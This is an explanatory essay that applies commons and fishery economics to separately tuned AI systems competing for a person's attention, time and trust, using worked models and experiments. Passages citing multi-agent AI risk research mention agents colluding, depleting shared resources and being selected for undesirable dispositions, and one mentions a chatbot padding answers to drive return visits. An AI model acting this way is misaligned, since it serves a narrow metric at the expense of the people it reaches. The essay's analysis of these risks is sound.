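# Separate AI Systems Competing for the Same Human Attention, Time and Trust

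## The question and the ideas it rests on

Recommender systems, advertising software, notification engines, chatbots and automated sales agents all draw on the attention, time and trust of the people they reach. Different companies build these systems and tune them to their own measures of success. Economists have understood since the 1950s how boat owners who each act sensibly in their own financial interest can together wipe out the earnings of a whole fishery. It is less settled whether separately tuned systems do something similar to a person's attention, time and trust.

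On an ordinary working day, an office manager might open a video feed over breakfast. The software picks each clip because similar clips have kept people like her watching. A shopping app interrupts with a price cut on shoes she looked at last week; its maker counts opened notifications and purchases. At work she asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, and it ends its answer by offering to draft two more, which helps the vendor if it tracks return visits. In the afternoon an automated sales agent, which writes and sends its own emails, follows up for the third time because its operator counts meetings booked. On the train home she opens a news article, and before the page loads, ad-bidding software buys the space between two paragraphs for an advertiser that counts sales. Each company's number has improved slightly, but none of the companies has measured what its system took away from the other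 four or from her.

### Proxies and side effects

Minutes watched, notifications opened and meetings booked are proxies, measurable quantities that engineers tune a system to raise in place of what its owner or the person wants. The video company wants viewers who are glad they watched and who still subscribe next year, but tonight it can only count minutes. For a while, minutes rise along with satisfaction and retention. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it hard. A feed can gain minutes from clips that viewers regret watching, and past some point extra minutes mean a worse product.

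Even a perfect measure of the shopping app maker's long-run profit would leave out the loss to another company whose sales email the office manager deletes unread because the morning's alerts used up her patience. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. An app that sends only useful alerts may create a benefit of this kind by leaving her readier to look at the next alert from any sender. Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a company's measure and its own aim, so the externality would remain even if that gap closed. The two problems are easy to confuse because both look like too many notifications.

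### Attention as something that runs out

The idea that information uses up attention goes back to a 1971 essay on organizations by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the main passages. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the street soon had many rabbits and little lettuce. Simon argued that information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide how to share out the attention that is left.

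Simon also observed that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and he urged his friends to work out what a newspaper cost them once they included the hours spent reading it. The same calculation applies to the sales agent's emails. Suppose the agent's operator spends a tenth of a cent to write and send an email, and the recipient takes twenty seconds to read and dismiss it. For someone who earns $30 an hour, those twenty seconds are worth about 17 cents, well over a hundred times what the operator spent.

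He thought people have enough common sense to protect themselves from the worst of this, and he passed on his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. He also said that a new information system lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, a chatbot would pass when it summarizes forty emails in a paragraph and fail when it answers a one-line question with a page.

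### Fisheries and pastures

Simon's essay explains why attention is scarce. Scarcity alone does not produce overuse. Bread, for example, is scarce but not overused. The economics of fishing explains why separate users of a resource might take too much of it.

In the summer of 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island for his country's fisheries department. As Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, he found that landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, above all in the lobster fishery. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, blamed the lack of ownership of the fish. Someone deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch, because that is what he can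 expect to land. He has no reason to count the fish that his arrival takes out of other people's nets. So boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat and no profit is left.

Gordon's algebra is short. The fish population P falls as the total catch L rises, so P = a − bL. The catch depends on fishing effort E and on how many fish there are, so L = cEP. Each unit of effort costs q, which makes the total cost qE, and the fishermen together keep R = L − qE, with fish and money in the same units. Putting the first equation into the second gives

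L = acE / (1 + bcE),

so each extra unit of effort adds less to the catch than the one before. R is at its highest where (1 + bcE)² = ac/q. Free entry carries on until R is zero, which happens where 1 + bcE = ac/q. Now suppose that the very first unit of effort brings in four times what it costs, so that ac/q = 4. The fishermen as a group do best at bcE = 1, and free entry takes them to bcE = 3. They put in three times the effort, land half as much fish again, and have nothing left over.

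That best point for the group is the joint optimum. For the systems in the office manager's day, it is the level of total use that gives the systems' owners, taken together, the most value. Overuse is total use beyond that level, and it can occur without collapse. In Gordon's fishery, the fish are still there and the catch is higher than it was at the optimum, but the surplus has disappeared.

Parent and colleagues also find that biology played very little part in the 1954 model. Three years later, the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied a proper account of how fish populations grow. The small role of biology makes the analogy with attention somewhat easier to defend, because the result comes from newcomers who respond to the average return and ignore what they take from everyone else, which can happen outside fisheries. Gordon himself extended the argument to common pasture and petroleum.

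The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous, apparently without drawing on the fisheries literature. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives nearly all of what it sells for, a gain of about +1. The damage from overgrazing is spread over every herdsman, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and so does everyone else. If ten herdsmen share the damage equally, an extra animal profits its owner as long as the total damage it does is less than ten times what it earns.

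Hardin's main subject was human population growth, but he mentions advertising twice. He treats pollution as the commons problem in reverse, with people putting something in instead of taking something out, and his pollutants include "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs" as well as sewage and fumes. Near the end he complains about advertisers on radio and television. He also says that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time, which applies rather well to notifications. A plainsman who killed a bison only for its tongue did little harm when the herds were vast, but would appal people now that few are left. By the same reasoning, a daily alert that is a courtesy on a quiet phone becomes a nuisance on one that already delivers sixty.

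Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, sets out a standard version of Hardin's pasture as a game for two herders. If each grazes half of what the meadow can feed, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze as many animals as they like, both make nothing. If only one holds back, that one loses 1 and the other makes 11. Whatever the neighbour does, a herder earns one unit more by grazing freely (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both end up at zero. That outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For tuned systems, "better" means better on the system's own measure. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily desirable, and here both herders would prefer that both hold back.

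Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who won the Nobel prize in 2009, described this game mainly to warn against relying on it. People who share a meadow or a fishing ground can often change the rules, unlike the jailed prisoners in the original dilemma. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred local fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites and then move along by one site every day. Whoever has a good site on a given morning is sure to be there, so a cheat is very likely to be noticed. Ostrom used cases like this to develop the design principles for shared resources that her later readers cite most.

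Her work also defines the central term, common-pool resource, as a resource that many users can draw on, that is hard to close off, and that has less left for others when one user takes some. The resource need not be natural, since Ostrom lists mainframe computers beside forests and groundwater in *Reformulating the Commons*. The term also doesn't imply that anyone may take what they like. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a classification of shared resources in AI, stresses that Hardin described open access, with no rules on use, and that many common-pool resources have had rules and limited membership for centuries.

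### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the case that separate AI systems overuse a person goes as follows.

1. A person's attention, time and trust are finite, and what one system draws leaves less for the others.
2. Nobody effectively limits access: neither the person, nor the maker of the phone or the inbox, nor a regulator, nor the companies by agreement.
3. Each system's proxy omits its effect on the rest.
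4. So total use exceeds the joint optimum.
5. More systems, or stronger optimization of each one, make the excess worse.

The fourth premise is the standard conclusion from the first three. Ostrom reports that ordinary resource economics expects total withdrawals to exceed the economic optimum wherever a number of users have access to a common-pool resource. The conclusion depends on all three premises. If an hour on the video feed comes out of the office manager's sleep and not out of her time for the other systems, the feed may be bad for her, but it has taken nothing from those systems. If her phone holds back all but a few alerts, the situation is closer to Alanya than to Hardin's pasture. And if one company owns both the feed and the shopping app and adjusts each for its effect on the other, that company bears part of the externality itself.

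The fifth premise makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. Hardin's arithmetic supports the claim about numbers, since each herdsman's share of the damage shrinks as the number of herdsmen grows, but it doesn't cover optimization. The worry about optimization rests more on Goodhart's law, because a stronger optimizer may push a flawed proxy further from its goal and take more from everyone else in doing so. The two faults compound if the flawed proxy and the shared resource together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. They might also partly cancel, for instance if a badly chosen measure happened to make a system send less.

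The joint optimum counts value to the owners of the systems, which may differ from the person's own interest. Five companies could settle on the number of interruptions that maximizes their combined profit, and the office manager could still reasonably want half as many. So evidence that she would like fewer is not by itself evidence of overuse.

### Where AI safety research puts the problem

Most work on AI safety examines one system at a time and looks for ways it fails its owner or user. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures that need at least two systems. It sorts them into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate although others need them to compete. The paper defines conflict very broadly. When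 interests are partly shared and partly opposed, any outcome counts as conflict if one party could be made better off without hurting another. This includes depletion of a common resource, such as Gordon's fishery at zero profit, even if there is no dispute between the people fishing.

Their everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. They also expect companies to deploy agents that use or manage shared resources, from communication networks and web services to roads and natural resources. They warn that ungoverned agents could rapidly deplete these resources, citing experiments in which language models had to share a simulated lake or pasture. The same reasoning applies to human attention, though they don't list it. More generally, aligning each agent with its own principal, the party it acts for, does not prevent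 conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The third premise would still hold even if all five systems in the office manager's day served their owners faithfully.

Two of the seven risk factors in the catalogue bear directly on shared resources. One is selection pressure, by which competition can favour agents with undesirable dispositions. The other is the difficulty of making commitments that others can trust; a shopping app that halved its alerts could not make its rivals do the same. Hammond and colleagues also point to David Manheim, who in 2019 described multi-agent failures as products of over-optimization, an idea close to Goodhart's law. They consider his account helpful but too narrow to cover every risk factor.

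*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, sorts these systems into three tiers by who is in charge. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures appear at the scale of whole populations. The office manager's day is nearest to the third, although her phone and her inbox each have an owner who could impose rules. The fit is also loose because the framework is mostly about how agents deal with each other, not with people. Garrido-Merchán's classification has a similar gap, since its five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) are all inputs to AI. However, one of the failures that Reid and colleagues name,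 oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene, does involve a shortage of human time.

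## How attention, time and trust differ as shared resources

A lobster ground recovers if boats leave it alone, and next year's catch depends on how many lobsters remain this autumn. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper on overuse among groups of language-model agents, includes this regrowth in its definition of a common-pool resource. In Schaefer's account of fish populations, the sustainable catch is largest when the stock is half of what the waters could support. Attention, time and trust each regrow differently, if they regrow at all. So the first two premises of the argument, that one system's use leaves less for the others and that nobody effectively limits access, need checking separately for each resource.

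### What runs down and what comes back

Economists call a quantity that arrives at some rate a flow, and one that builds up and can run down a stock. Time is a flow with a fixed rate. The office manager gets twenty-four hours tomorrow however she spends today. An hour on the video feed can't go to anything else, but it doesn't deplete a stock. This limits the damage that systems can do to each other through time alone. If the feed takes ten minutes from the shopping app, and a minute is worth the same to both companies, they have lost nothing overall. They lose jointly only if the minutes go where they are worth less, or if the companies spend money competing for them.

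Attention is what she takes in during those hours. It is also a flow, but she probably takes in less of each alert as they multiply, reading a lone one properly but swiping away the sixtieth. The best-known related laboratory result concerns long watches rather than many senders. *The Multi-Trillion-Dollar Battle for Your Attention Is Built on a Lie* (Burnett, Loh and Schmidt, 2026) describes how the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was working on wartime radar, sat hundreds of recruits in front of a clock whose second hand occasionally jumped two beats. After about half an hour, they began to miss many of the jumps. The experiment used only one clock, so extending the result to a phone with thirty senders is an inference, though a reasonable one.

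Burnett and colleagues tell the story to attack the idea behind it. They hold that "real attention cannot be measured with a stopwatch or an app", and that the trouble started when people treated it as a measurable quantity. They may well be right about the attention we give a friend on a walk. But the argument about competing systems depends only on a narrower kind of attention, noticing and reading, because that is what the senders compete for.

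Attention may also wear down. Crokidakis (2026), in *Collective attention under digital exposure*, models a population's capacity for sustained attention as a number x between 0 and 1. Rest restores it at a rate r, and digital exposure T erodes it with strength α:

dx/dt = r(1 − x) − αTx.

Attention settles at x = r/(r + αT). With r and α both set to 1, one unit of exposure leaves attention at a half, and three units leave it at a quarter. If we assume that the senders' total take is exposure multiplied by attention, which Crokidakis does not, the take is rT/(r + αT). This has the same form as Gordon's formula for the catch. Tripling exposure from one unit to three raises the take by only half, just as tripling the effort did in his fishery example.

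Crokidakis offers no data, so the resemblance shows only that attention could behave like a fishery. Much depends on r, the rate at which attention recovers. If a night's sleep restores attention fully, heavy use today leaves no less for tomorrow's senders, and attention is nearly as safe from depletion as time. If recovery takes months, attention is closer to a stock that heavy use can deplete.

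Trust looks like a stock from the start. Suppose the office manager discovers that a friendly, personal-sounding email came from a sales agent that had sent four thousand others like it. She will be warier of the next stranger's email, and will probably still be warier a month later. Her willingness to open such emails built up through earlier ones that were worth opening, and a night's sleep does not restore it. If she cannot tell honest senders from the rest, they all share a collective reputation, which one careless operator can damage for everybody.

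*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes a similar problem with professional expertise. Companies rely on experienced people to check AI output while cutting the junior jobs in which people gain that experience, so they may use up expertise faster than it regrows. Overfishing shows up in falling catches, but the loss of expertise shows up in employment patterns over a generation. Trust might decline just as gradually, with each sender noticing only a drop in its own reply rate. Of the three resources, trust is the most like a fishery, and its recovery rate is the hardest to estimate.

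### Where the minutes go

For time, the first premise requires that minutes spent on one system would otherwise have gone to another. Aridor (2022) tested this in *The Social Network Mixtape* by installing monitoring software on people's phones for five weeks and using parental controls to block Instagram or YouTube for one or two of those weeks. People who lost Instagram spent 22.4% more time on other social apps, and perhaps 10% more on messaging and similar apps. People who lost YouTube spent 15.2% more time on social apps but no detectable extra time on other entertainment.

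Both groups also moved considerable time off the phone. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), the published version, reports the same shift to nondigital activities. Economists call the fraction of given-up time that goes to a named alternative the diversion ratio, and the first premise is only as strong as the diversion ratios between the systems in question. Some of the displaced time stayed with the same company. Facebook's other apps, including WhatsApp and Messenger, gained 17.9% when Instagram was unavailable, and a company has reason to notice when its own products take time from each other.

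Some online activities even increase each other's use. Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2022), in *Where Does the Time Go?*, used records of every website that nearly 10,000 American households visited in alternate months of 2016–17 and 2019–20. Heavy users of one thing online tend to be heavy users of everything, so raw correlations are weak evidence of which activities displace others. To get closer to cause and effect, Wallsten and colleagues predicted social media time from the number of phones in the household, streaming time from the number of streaming devices, and news time from the number of newspapers per head in the state.

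On these estimates, social media and streaming compete. An extra minute of social media removes 0.28 minutes of streaming, and an extra minute of streaming removes 0.15 minutes of social media. Social media and news are complements, meaning that more of one brings more of the other. An extra minute of social media adds 0.12 minutes of news, which is plausible, since people follow links. The estimate that an extra minute of news adds 18 minutes of social media is implausible. We can be more confident in the direction of these effects than in their size. The method is fragile because it counts every visit as two minutes, however long the person stayed, and because a household with many phones may read more news for reasons unrelated to social media.

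Even so, it matters to the argument whether one activity's effect on another is positive or negative. When two activities are complements, the externality between them is a benefit, so a social feed that reduced its own use to help newspapers would reduce their readership too.

### Is attention a commons?

The best-known case for calling attention a commons is Matthew Crawford's essay *The Cost of Paying Attention* (2015). Crawford describes a supermarket card terminal that showed him advertisements while he waited to enter his PIN. He found more in the trays at airport security, where he warns that a traveller could easily miss a memory stick against a picture of lipsticks. He proposes an "attentional commons", to be protected as air and water are. He wants to protect silence, which he defines as "the condition of not being addressed", and observes that an airport's business lounge sells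 this silence back to those who can pay.

Anyone can put on headphones, but Crawford answers that a room full of people wearing them has lost the chance of a stray glance or conversation. That is a good argument for protecting shared places like airports. It applies much less to the office manager's phone, which she doesn't share with anybody.

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, make an economic case for treating attention as a shared resource, as part of a proposal to tax attention capture. Their two tests, rivalry and the difficulty of keeping users out, are close to Ostrom's. They consider attention clearly rivalrous, since a person can take in only one thing at a time. They concede that people can in theory keep others out by choosing what to look at. But a person shouting nearby gets attention whether or not anyone grants it, and they think notifications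 work in a similar way. They are more confident that it is hard to keep users out of collective attention, the combined attention of a platform's whole audience, because anyone who posts can draw on it unless the platform bans or demotes them.

The opposing view is that a person's attention already belongs to that person. In *Selling interrupt rights*, Fahlman (2002) starts from the claim that "my attention is a valuable commodity" and says strangers should pay to interrupt it. He points out that the recipient owns the telephone that rings and the computer that files the message, so the recipient could set the terms. If he is right, people need better ways to control who interrupts them, and nobody needs to manage attention jointly.

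American law gives some support to both sides. Caputo (2025) argues in *"Quiet" Enjoyment* that judges have protected an unstated right to attention since the early twentieth century, for example by letting householders sue over noise and smells that did no physical harm. The protection is weaker away from home and against unwanted email. In 1951 a federal appeals court found that loudspeakers on Washington's streetcars violated passengers' "freedom of attention", but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 California case, the court held that the working time Intel's staff lost to a former employee's unwanted emails did not injure the company's computers, any more than an unpleasant letter injures a mailbox.

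Whether access is open depends heavily on the channel. Both premises hold for an open mailbox, because anyone with the address can write to it at almost no cost, and each message the office manager reads takes time from the rest. A filter helps, but it must let some strangers through or the mailbox no longer serves its purpose. Fahlman complains that checking the rejected mail for mistakes defeats the purpose of filtering.

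A phone number is easier to guard, but guarding it also shuts out welcome callers, which is the main drawback. Fahlman describes the trouble with an unlisted number. Its owner must decide whether to give it to each shop clerk and mechanic, must tell all her friends if it leaks and she has to change it, and can't be reached by strangers she would have been glad to hear from. Switching the phone off has the same drawback, since she may miss an important call.

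If a user pays monthly for an app and turns off its notifications, the app reaches her only when she opens it. She still can't spend those minutes on anything else, so her time remains rivalrous, but access to it is no longer open. The app is then an ordinary purchase, much like a book.

Attention is a commons in some channels and not in others. The fences objection is correct about the cause, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense only has to be hard to close off. A mailbox fits well enough, since its owner can't close it without losing mail she wants. The objection does, however, favour better locks over joint management as the remedy.

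### Two counts of harm

In Gordon's fishery, the only losers are the people fishing, and the interests of the fish are not counted. Here the resource is a person, so her gains and losses have to be counted separately from those of the systems' owners, since either side can gain while the other loses.

When an hour of video cuts into the office manager's sleep, only she loses. If rival video services spend heavily on better clips to win the same evening from each other, their profits shrink, perhaps to nothing, while she gets better videos. With the sales emails, both sides may lose, because if she deletes them all unread, the senders have wasted their effort and she misses the one offer she wanted.

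A remedy therefore needs checking on both accounts. Nobody has to ask whether the rota at Alanya suits the fish.

### Can people guard their own time?

Unlike a fish stock, a person with interests can also defend herself. If people did this well, the second premise would fail for time even without help from phone makers or regulators. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most careful test, a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

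One randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the tool, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already using their phones the way they wanted.

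The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during that period. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using less now makes it easier to use less later, and heavy use of a habit-forming app this month makes heavy use next month more likely. The app's owner therefore has a reason to take more of people's time now. A fisherman has no such reason to take more fish, since a heavy catch this year leaves less for next year.

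Using these results in a model of habit and temptation, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, about 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the figure at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. It values the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across American users. It compares this loss with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. Both figures measure effects on the users themselves, and they suggest that people can overuse something considerably and still be glad to have it.

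The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram adverts as the pandemic was beginning. The surveys guided them through setting their limits, so a menu option alone would probably achieve less. Reweighting the sample to better match the country's population made the self-control estimate larger. The experiment did not directly test competition between systems, and a single app with no rivals could cause the same trouble.

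Even perfect self-control may not be enough where staying away has a social cost. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put prices on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The answers had consequences, because the researchers later drew a random sum and made a real offer to students whose answers implied that they would accept it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a brief on the work, give the averages for over 1,000 students:

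| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student leaves | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Others at the university are also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| The student and all participants there leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user wanted compensation for leaving alone but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Students who didn't use the apps would have paid even more for that. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included because it has no social side. Among users who would have preferred that their app not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

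The TikTok result is less clear than the averages suggest. 60% of its users placed a negative monetary value on its existence, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. College students may also feel the pressure more than older people. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the finding.

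The externality in this experiment is between students, each of whom makes it harder for the others to abstain, whereas the five premises describe an externality between systems. Product design links the two, because a company can raise demand by making it worse to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of X, which blocks full threads for people without an account, and they suspect that some notifications are designed to exploit the fear of missing out. They see no obvious reason why having more separate platforms in a market would make it easier to abstain.

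## Why separate users take too much: two models

In the office manager's inbox, one sender's email takes attention from the next, and she can't block strangers without losing mail she wants. A small game with invented numbers is enough to show that, under these conditions, senders who each look after their own results will together send too much. A richer model, from the economics of advertising, shows what happens as sending gets cheaper.

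### A game with any number of senders

Suppose that n systems send messages to the same person on the same day. System i sends x_i messages, and X is the total from all the systems. Each message is worth 12 − X to the system that sent it. A single message is therefore worth 11, but if there are twelve, the person stops reading and every message is worth 0. Sending a message uses no resources. Each system's measure is exactly what its owner wants, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

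Together the systems earn X(12 − X). This is highest at the joint optimum, X = 6, where six messages worth 6 each bring in 36. A single owner of all the systems would send six messages.

Two separate owners would send more than six messages between them. If each sends three, each earns 18. If one system then sends a fourth, the value of every message falls from 6 to 5, so that system earns 20 and the other earns 15. The sender gains 2 and the other system loses 3, but the loss appears only in the other company's figures. The second system can then raise its own earnings from 15 to 16 by also sending a fourth message, which reduces the first system's earnings to 16. Neither would gain from sending a fifth, so both end up with 16 when they could have had 18.

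The same step is easy to find in the algebra. One more message brings in about 12 − X and takes 1 off the worth of every message already there. For the group, that loss is X, so the group should stop when 12 − X = X. System i feels the loss only on its own x_i messages, so it carries on until 12 − X = x_i. The damage to everyone else, X − x_i, has dropped out of the calculation. When all n systems reason this way, each sends 12 − X messages, so X = n(12 − X), which gives

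X = 12n / (n + 1).

| Systems | Messages from each | Total messages | Worth of each message | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

With eleven systems, each sends one message, so an operator accused of flooding the inbox could truthfully say it had sent only one. Going from five systems to eleven adds only one message to the total but removes nearly half of the remaining value. As n grows further, the total approaches 12 and the value approaches zero, as it did in Gordon's fishery under free entry.

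This supports the fifth premise on numbers but not on stronger optimization, because every system in the game already optimizes perfectly.

The arithmetic is the same as in a model of rival sellers that the French mathematician Augustin Cournot published in 1838, with messages in place of goods and worth in place of price. Cournot's sellers also produce more than is best for them jointly, but their customers benefit because prices fall. So the game shows that the senders hurt each other, but it can't show whether they hurt the recipient, because 12 − X doesn't include the recipient's interests. It also assumes that each message is worth less when there are more of them.

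### Senders who pay and a reader who stops

In *Information Congestion* (2008), Anderson and de Palma explain where the value goes. They study junk mail, spam and telemarketing, and note that Americans were leaving 46% of their bulk mail unopened.

Their senders differ in how much they stand to gain, and θ is a sender's place in the ranking from most profitable (0) to least profitable (1). A sender at θ expects a profit of π(θ) if the recipient examines its message. Each sender can send at most one message, and sending it costs every sender the same amount, γ. The recipient examines φ messages, measured as a fraction of the number of potential senders, so φ = 0.3 means that she examines as many messages as 30% of them could send.

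If more messages than φ arrive, there is congestion. She can't tell from the outside which ones are worth opening, so she picks at random, and each message has a chance of φ/n, where n is the share of senders who write. A sender writes if that chance times its profit covers its cost. The most profitable senders therefore write, and the last one to do so just breaks even:

(φ/n) π(n) = γ.

In an example with 100 potential senders, the recipient reads 30 messages. The top sender earns $10 if she reads its message and the bottom one earns $1, so π = 10 − 9θ. Solving the equation gives n = 3/(γ + 2.7). If a message costs $2 to send, 64 senders write and she reads 47% of their messages. If the cost falls to $1.10, 79 write and she reads 38%.

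Each of the fifteen newcomers checked that its own chance of being read was worth $1.10, but none counted the fall in the other senders' chances from 47% to 38%. Newcomers to Gordon's fishery also ignored the loss to others.

Cheaper sending still raises the senders' combined profit, from about $86 to $107, because they save on postage. But if only the top 30 had written and she had read them all, they could have earned about $200 at the higher cost and $227 at the lower. Congestion therefore costs them a similar amount in both cases, $113 and $120. When sending is cheaper, spending on unread messages falls from $68 to $54, while the loss from her reading worse prospects in place of better ones rises from $46 to $66.

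### When the reader decides how much to read

So far we have assumed that she reads 30 messages regardless of what arrives. Anderson and de Palma's main addition is to let her choose how many to read. Each message takes more effort than the one before. She can't know a message's value before she opens it, so she reads until the effort of one more equals the average value of the messages in the pile. In symbols, C′(φ) = s_av(n), where φ is the number of messages she reads, n is the number sent, C is her total effort, and s_av is the average value to her of the messages sent.

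A message's profit to the sender and its value to the recipient often go together, because a company earns from an offer only if somebody wants it. When they do, each new low-ranked sender lowers the average value of the messages, and the recipient reads less. The newcomer then harms the other senders in two ways, by adding to the messages she has to get through and by making her less willing to read them.

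To continue the example, let the top sender's message be worth $1 to her and the bottom one's nothing, and let her read at the rate φ = 0.44 × s_av. At a sending cost of $2, this gives almost exactly the earlier result. At $1.10 it doesn't:

| | Sending costs $2 | Sending costs $1.10, she still reads 30 | Sending costs $1.10, she adjusts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senders who write | 64 | 79 | 77 |
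| Messages she reads | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Share of messages she reads | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Senders' combined profit | $86 | $107 | $94 |

Her reaction removes more than half of what the senders had gained from the lower cost. She also loses, because the value she gets from her mail, net of the effort, falls by about 18%.

The joint optimum in this version is 36 messages, and she would willingly read all of them. At a sending cost of $2, the senders would make about $230 in total instead of $86, and she would be about 45% better off than she is with 64 messages. The fourth premise holds here, and the overuse harms both sides.

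Anderson and de Palma identify two externalities. Senders ignore the other senders whose messages they crowd out, which is why Anderson and de Palma describe attention as common property. The recipient ignores the profit that senders lose when she stops reading. Fisheries have no counterpart to the second externality, because fish don't choose how many of them are available to catch.

They also list four sources of loss under congestion. Senders pay for messages that nobody examines. The recipient spends effort on messages about things she doesn't want. She misses messages about things she would have wanted, and their senders lose the profit.

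Because of the second externality, the equilibrium of 64 messages is slightly too few if we add up everyone's dollars in the example, hers and the senders', even though it is far too many for the senders' combined profit. At a cost of $2, the total is highest when 73 senders write and she reads every message, since each message earns its sender more than it costs her. She would be about $15 worse off than with an empty inbox, so somebody would have to pay her. Anderson and de Palma's formal solution is to tax senders and subsidize reading, though they point out that a recipient could collect the subsidy by pretending to have read.

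### Too few messages, or the wrong ones

When sending is expensive enough, congestion disappears. In the example, this happens above a cost of about $6.75. At $8.20, only 20 senders write, although the recipient would happily read up to 40 messages of that quality. She would benefit from a twenty-first message, but its sender would lose money and has no reason to count her benefit. In such cases too few messages are sent, and a small subsidy for sending would raise total value. This shortfall appears only when the recipient's gains are counted, because the senders as a group would not gain from sending more. A falling cost of sending therefore helps at first. In the example, everyone benefits until the cost reaches $6.75, and congestion starts below that.

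The mix of messages can also be wrong. Suppose that sellers of a dubious supplement earn $5 from each message she reads, which is worth 10 cents to her, while local theatres earn $3 from a message worth $4 to her. If there are plenty of supplement sellers, they keep joining until the chance of earning $5 only just covers the cost of sending a message. The chance of earning $3 then doesn't cover it, so the theatres stop sending, even though their messages create more value in total. Anderson and de Palma compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In the extreme case, she expects so little from her mail that she opens none of it, and Anderson and de Palma mention people who closed their email accounts because of spam.

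Raising the cost of sending can backfire when the senders who profit least have the most to offer the recipient. In one example, only the less profitable half of the senders have anything of value to the recipient. If a message costs more than an eighth of the top sender's profit, the only equilibrium is that nobody writes and nobody reads. The model's usual result, that a higher cost improves the mail, depends on the more profitable senders also being the more useful ones.

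The office manager doesn't open mail at random. She can see subject lines and names, and she deletes much of her mail on sight. Anderson and de Palma allow for this by having the recipient first sort messages into yes, no and maybe. A good filter reduces the reading, but the messages in the maybe pile still compete for attention, so congestion reappears there. Their conclusions still hold, at least when a message's chance of an immediate "no" is unrelated to its sender's profit.

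### Targeting, rivals and repeats

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. His recipients have a fixed capacity for messages, so clutter can't discourage them from reading, but each sender values some recipients more than others. When sending is cheap, senders write even to people who probably won't be interested. A higher cost makes senders drop those people, so each sender's messages stand out more to the people it most wants to reach. The cost shifts screening from recipients, who don't know what a message contains, to senders, who do.

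Van Zandt finds that a tax on cheap messages can leave every sender better off, but only if the senders get the money back in lump sums or know enough about the recipients. In Anderson and de Palma's main model, by contrast, a tax always drives some senders out, and those senders lose. The discussion-paper version of Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* reports that a higher cost of sending messages helps most recipients but not all. The obvious losers would be people who were getting too little mail.

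*Information Congestion* assumes that every sender offers something different, so no sender takes another's customers. Its authors acknowledge that much junk mail comes from companies selling the same thing, such as credit cards. In such a market, senders may overfish both the reader's attention and the pool of customers.

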